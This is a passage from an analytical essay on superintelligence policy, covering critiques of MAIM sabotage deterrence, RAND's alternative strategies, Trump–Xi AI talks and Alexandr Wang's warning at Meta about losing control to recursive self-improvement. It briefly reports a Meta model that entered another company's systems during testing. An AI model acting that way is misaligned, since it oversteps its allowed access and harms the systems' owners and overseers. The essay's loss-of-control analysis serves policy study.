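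Hendrycks and Khoja reply that failure would have worse consequences. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if nobody attacked, and would face increasingly harsh measures. Refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions and give others grounds to escalate. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes deterrence depend on rivals being willing to escalate towards war, not just to sabotage computers.

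They also claim less for MAIM than its name suggests, saying it "does not need to prevent ASI development" to be useful because it could slow a race or steer a country away from the riskiest methods. Delaney also sets a modest test of success, a delay of at least six months. He thinks sabotage could cause such a delay while computing power remains concentrated in a few places, though the United States might respond by building hardened underground sites or spreading training across many smaller ones.

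### Whether the threats would start a war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that early or mistaken attacks are a real danger. They blame the race to superintelligence for this danger and argue that agreed steps, constant talks and inspections would make such attacks less likely than they would be in a race with no rules.

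Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that America leads and China attacks. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if America alone got superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected this, would carry out attacks causing a delay of six months or more, and a 60 per cent chance that America would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent.

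His figures also imply, though he doesn't say so, about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and America carries on anyway. The chance that China attacks is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), and America doesn't back down in two-fifths of those cases. The chance that MAIM works after an attack is therefore only about 25 per cent. Not all of the cases in which America carries on end in war, and the inputs are one person's guesses, but they make it hard to call MAIM a safe option, even for someone who thinks the alternatives are worse.

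The case for deterrence by sabotage depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the US or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances, slowed by testing and manufacturing, in which case no single moment would justify a war. I find Mazarr's view more convincing for factories and armies than for software, where a lab can use an improvement almost immediately.

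### Competing without a monopoly, and Wang's part in the paper

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that the United States compete hard with China while accepting that neither country should seize sole control of superintelligence. They would compete instead in chips, drones and the wide use of AI, because a country that stays strong in these areas has less to fear from its rival.

Building more chips makes a country more competitive and also brings it closer to being able to make a bid for superintelligence. A rival counting data centres from outside can't tell which the country intends, so without inspections, each side will see the other's permitted competition as the start of a forbidden bid.

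MAIM would also restrain America more than China while American labs lead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed introducing the paper, discusses how Washington might respond if Beijing were ahead, which is the easier case for an American reader to accept. If American labs are ahead, the same reasoning gives Beijing grounds to sabotage the companies that Wang had urged Trump to help win.

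Wang co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", and the text doesn't show which parts are his. Its advice on drones and military AI resembles his 2023 testimony, unlike its passages on loss of control. He signed the whole paper, so it is fair to hold him to its positions, but not to treat every sentence as his own wording. In November 2026 he warned about loss of control in an essay of his own.

### Rival strategies and the Trump–Xi talks in 2026

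Two of the RAND critics later proposed alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each hides, disperses and defends its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This emphasis on resilience is nearly the reverse of MAIM, under which heavy protection is a provocation. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also make it easier for a country to race for superintelligence behind its defences.

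By contrast, *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, proposes a plan that deliberately adopts "mutually assured compute destruction" and delays superintelligence until 2040. The plan would also make all AI research public, which would make detection considerably easier, but it would require far more from governments and companies than MAIM does.

RAND published a broader strategy in 2026 called "Freedom of Action". In the newsletter *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes its main advice as spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows which approach is right. The money would go to AI safety, ways to verify agreements, modernising the security agencies and preparing society for AI emergencies.

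Deterrence is one of seven strategies that RAND considers, and its version is harsher than MAIM. America would halt its own frontier development above set thresholds, then use all its power to prevent or, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. RAND makes this depend on whether a state can suppress a rival's AI at all, which it lists among its five main uncertainties. Another is whether one country could gain a decisive advantage. MAIM assumes that both are possible. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles another of the seven strategies, "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way.

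Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in late September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

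Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' gathering in the city that day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

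MAIM needs a permanent channel between rivals because they have to tell each other what they would not tolerate. A red line at superintelligence also requires both governments to mean the same thing by "superintelligence", but they have just agreed to use the word for AI in general.

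## At Meta, from 2025 to the warning of November 2026

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and made Wang its first chief AI officer. He runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's most advanced models. Before joining Meta, he spent years selling data to AI labs and urging Washington to move faster on AI.

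Meta was behind its rivals. In *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, Goldman (2025) called the new lab a "bold bid for relevance" against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception in April, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, phoned Wang for advice soon afterwards. They spoke for about 44 minutes, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). Two days later Wang wrote to him in a long memo that, in Zuckerberg's position, he would mainly hire a few exceptional researchers and be willing to start again.

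The rebuilding was expensive. Wang said Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside many times at the end of 2025 to tell him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

### Personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg set out the lab's purpose in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. He wanted to give everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with using superintelligence to replace large parts of society. He also welcomed early signs that AI systems were improving themselves.

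Wang told the podcaster David Senra that he, his colleague Nat Friedman and others had helped to write that memo, according to a Chinese translation of the interview, Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). The memo presented self-improvement as good news, less than sixteen months before Wang warned that it could end human control. But the memo was about early signs of self-improvement and the warning was about a process without limits, so the two do not flatly contradict each other.

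Wang gave few interviews in his first year at Meta. According to Metacast's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, he first spoke about the company's AI plans on the *Core Memory* podcast in 2026, a month after Meta released Muse Spark, its new lab's first model. SuanNi summarizes him in *Alexandr Wang on Meta* as arguing that the AI contest was far from over. He also stressed safety and model welfare, the idea that AI systems might have interests that matter morally.

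On 8 September Meta launched an agent, also called Muse, that carries out personal tasks for its users. Wang wrote on X that it solves every problem it can until only "the human part, the wanting and the dreaming" is left. The technology writer John Gruber called this dystopian, arguing that doing and making things is what makes life worthwhile. Reece (2026) read the post more kindly, as a promise to free people from busywork, but worried about delegating so much power to Meta. Two months later Wang warned against a "handover" of society to AI. His own agent's tasks, such as buying tea, are far from such a handover, but he describes Muse as doing a very large share of the work.

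Wang and Zuckerberg promoted the agent and a new model, Muse Wonder, on John Collison's podcast on 12 October. They talked about shopping, smart glasses and how they came to bet more than $100 billion on AI. None of the episode's twelve chapter titles mentions safety or China (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). One is "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". In May 2025 Wang had told CSIS that the race with China might be winner-take-all, but the chapter may be about competition between companies.

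### Zuckerberg's case for spreading superintelligence

Wang works under a company position that Zuckerberg laid out at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence should belong to everyone rather than to a few institutions, and he thinks the main danger is concentrated power. He found it "surprising" that AI developers' discussion was so "filled with doom", and wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone who believed it would rush to build such a future.

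The essay also covers China, which had been Wang's subject. Zuckerberg wanted America and its allies to build energy supplies and infrastructure faster to stay ahead, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He also defended distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) while the Trump administration was promising to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

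Spreading AI widely could prevent one company or government from using it to dominate everyone else. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since a system nobody can control doesn't become safer when more people have it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, raised a similar objection when speaking to Chan and Ortutay. He asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

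Meta has not released everything it builds. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). On the day of the August essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-source model small enough to run on a personal computer, and said it would give developers a way to use the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. This is a compromise between Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for openness and the advice in "Superintelligence Strategy" that labs should guard their model weights, which can't be taken back once published.

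### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Wang published "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on Sunday 22 November 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, gives the most detailed account of its reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can now help with the hardest intellectual work. Wang's main evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two days earlier. He also cites models' success since December 2024 on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, their skill at hacking and acting as agents, and coding, which he calls nearly solved.
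2. The scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are therefore probably solved. What still keeps AI from greatly surpassing humans in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he presumably means connecting models to the tools, data and systems they need.
3. AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will automate it and improve themselves.
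4. It is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Research could move too fast for humans to understand or monitor, including research on biology and weapons.
5. People still have a choice. Wang calls it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He wants technology that gives everyone more agency, and thinks the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path" to build it.

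The fourth step contains two warnings. A lab could avoid the danger of self-improvement by limiting the process, but the warning about a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people makes no exception for labs that take precautions. If Wang is right about that, even a careful lab would be in trouble, and so would a company that aims to deliver superintelligence to everyone. Meta, however, may mean something much weaker by the word than "Superintelligence Strategy" does.

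The proof Wang relied on is sound. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

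Some reporters missed this, including Giella (2026), whose *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* still described the work as unchecked on 23 November. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge still has to explain the argument to other mathematicians, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules delay its $1 million prize by at least two years, but neither affects whether the proof is correct.

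### From a checked proof to automated research

Wang's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research. Lean definitively accepts or rejects each attempted proof, so it can identify a correct one even after a model has failed thousands of times. Few fields have such a check. In the French blog post *Superintelligence*, Sola (2026) contrasts a formal proof with health policy, which has to deal with bodies, institutions and values. Sola adds that human activities can't all be placed on a single scale of intellectual difficulty.

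Wang wrote that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. That may be true of the theory, but most of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which count as plumbing in Wang's terms.

AI research is easier to automate than medicine or bomb-making, because its experiments run on computers and many produce a score. But Wang told Senra that training a frontier model takes many months. A method that works on a small model can also fail on a large one, and somebody has to decide which experiments get the chips. Sola also cites energy, data and money as limits. All of these could slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it.

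Wang partly concedes the point by naming experimentation as one of the remaining gaps. His argument therefore also depends on AI closing that gap soon, and the Riemann proof is only weak evidence that it will. The proof is also evidence of a partnership between Claude and Alpöge. Sola objects to the idea that Claude solved the problem alone, because Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue. But the human share of the work may already have been shrinking, since Alpöge wrote that after he had guided Claude through the proof, it "began to leave me in awe".

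Researchers and commentators were already arguing about AI self-improvement when Wang wrote. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the AI safety debate should focus on runaway acceleration. In September, his blog had published Ramez Naam's argument that an intelligence explosion was not imminent.

Wang could be right to worry even if he is wrong that AI will automate all AI research. AI will probably first take over the work that can be scored automatically, and much of that work makes models more capable. Researchers have no tool that can check how a model will behave in untested situations the way Lean checks a proof. Capability research could therefore speed up well before the research needed to keep the resulting models under control.

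### What Wang did not ask for

Faisal (2026) points out in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* that the essay does not call for a halt. Kanchwala notes that Wang also doesn't say whether Meta's own approach is part of the "default path", so readers can't tell if he was criticising his employer or only its competitors.

Faisal, The New Indian Express in *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) and Lichtenberg in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) don't mention China in their accounts of Wang's essay. This is surprising, since Wang wrote the "AI war" letter. Anyone who wants American labs to change course has to explain what would happen if Chinese labs didn't. "Superintelligence Strategy" at least proposed MAIM as an answer, however doubtful.

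Wang's attack on the idea that superintelligence is inevitable also had a precedent. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) had criticised technology leaders for presenting it as certain and themselves as the only people who could make it safe. The criticism means more coming from someone in Wang's job, though the title of his piece, "Superintelligence is Arriving", somewhat weakens it.

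He also said little about what the alternative path would involve. Discussing the wider debate in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." Mowshowitz expects strong forces to push towards a handover once superintelligence exists, even if it is aligned, meaning that its goals are the ones its makers intended. If so, labs would have to decide what to build before they reach superintelligence, and Wang expressed a general wish for more human agency without specifying where they should stop.

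### The reaction

Lichtenberg reports that the post had more than 8 million views in its first half day. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness" and said elected officials should do everything they could to stop the frontier labs. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings people needed before they reacted properly.

Some members of Congress called for restrictions that Wang had not. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Cory Booker wanted Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement".

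In September Ansari had co-sponsored a bill along these lines, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Faisal writes that it would permanently ban superintelligence and would freeze the training and release of models built with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Neither version had cleared committee when Wang's essay appeared.

Wang answered Favreau the next day. "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," he wrote. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to keep each step safe. He cited Meta's decision to delay Muse by months, and Zuckerberg's call for all labs, including Meta's, to devote "the vast majority of compute" to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

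### Does Meta's record support the reply?

Faisal reports that Wang attributed the Muse delay to safety concerns. If Wang meant the agent, he had emphasized different problems when he spoke to Senra in October. He said then that the team began in February 2026, built a prototype in a week or two, and spent the next seven months fixing an unstable model and a poor user experience, testing and training the system on a list of more than a hundred capabilities. Those seven months would have ended at about the time of the September launch.

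Reliability and safety overlap in an agent that spends its users' money, so both accounts can be partly true. But a company would do most of this work for commercial reasons anyway, so the delay is weak evidence that Meta would hold back a product that worked well but was dangerous.

Zuckerberg's own remarks make it weaker. In an interview recorded days before the Muse launch, he called it "quite dangerous" that some labs were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He worried that a few people would control something very powerful. But a lab that finds its newest model hard to control may have good reason to keep it in-house, and Zuckerberg's principle would count against holding it back.

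The call on compute would address Wang's main fear more directly if labs followed it. But it isn't binding, and it concerns the share of compute devoted to self-improvement rather than the amount. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Devoting a tenth of a $140 billion budget to self-improvement would still mean spending $14 billion, about what Meta paid for its stake in Scale. This is a rough illustration, since capital spending also pays for buildings and for chips that last several years.

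Labs would also need to agree on what counts as self-improvement. Meta could use the same chips to serve customers by day and run AI researchers by night, and ordinary training for the next Muse model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Zuckerberg has described the purpose of the spending differently in the past, with serving customers as the fallback. On an earnings call reported by Gizmodo, he presented Meta's infrastructure as preparation for superintelligence, and said that if superintelligence took longer, the spare capacity would go to the core business, which is social media paid for by advertising.

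The first version of Meta's safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta couldn't reduce. It covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

The processes have also failed at least once. In August 2026, only days before Zuckerberg's essay, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Other developers' models had done similar things, and Meta may have tightened its controls in the three months before Wang's reply. Still, the incident was a small example of what Wang was warning about, and it happened at the company he was defending.

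Wang also wrote that the whole industry would probably have to act differently, which Meta can't bring about on its own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called for a coordinated slowdown, and Faisal reports that Zuckerberg rejected it.
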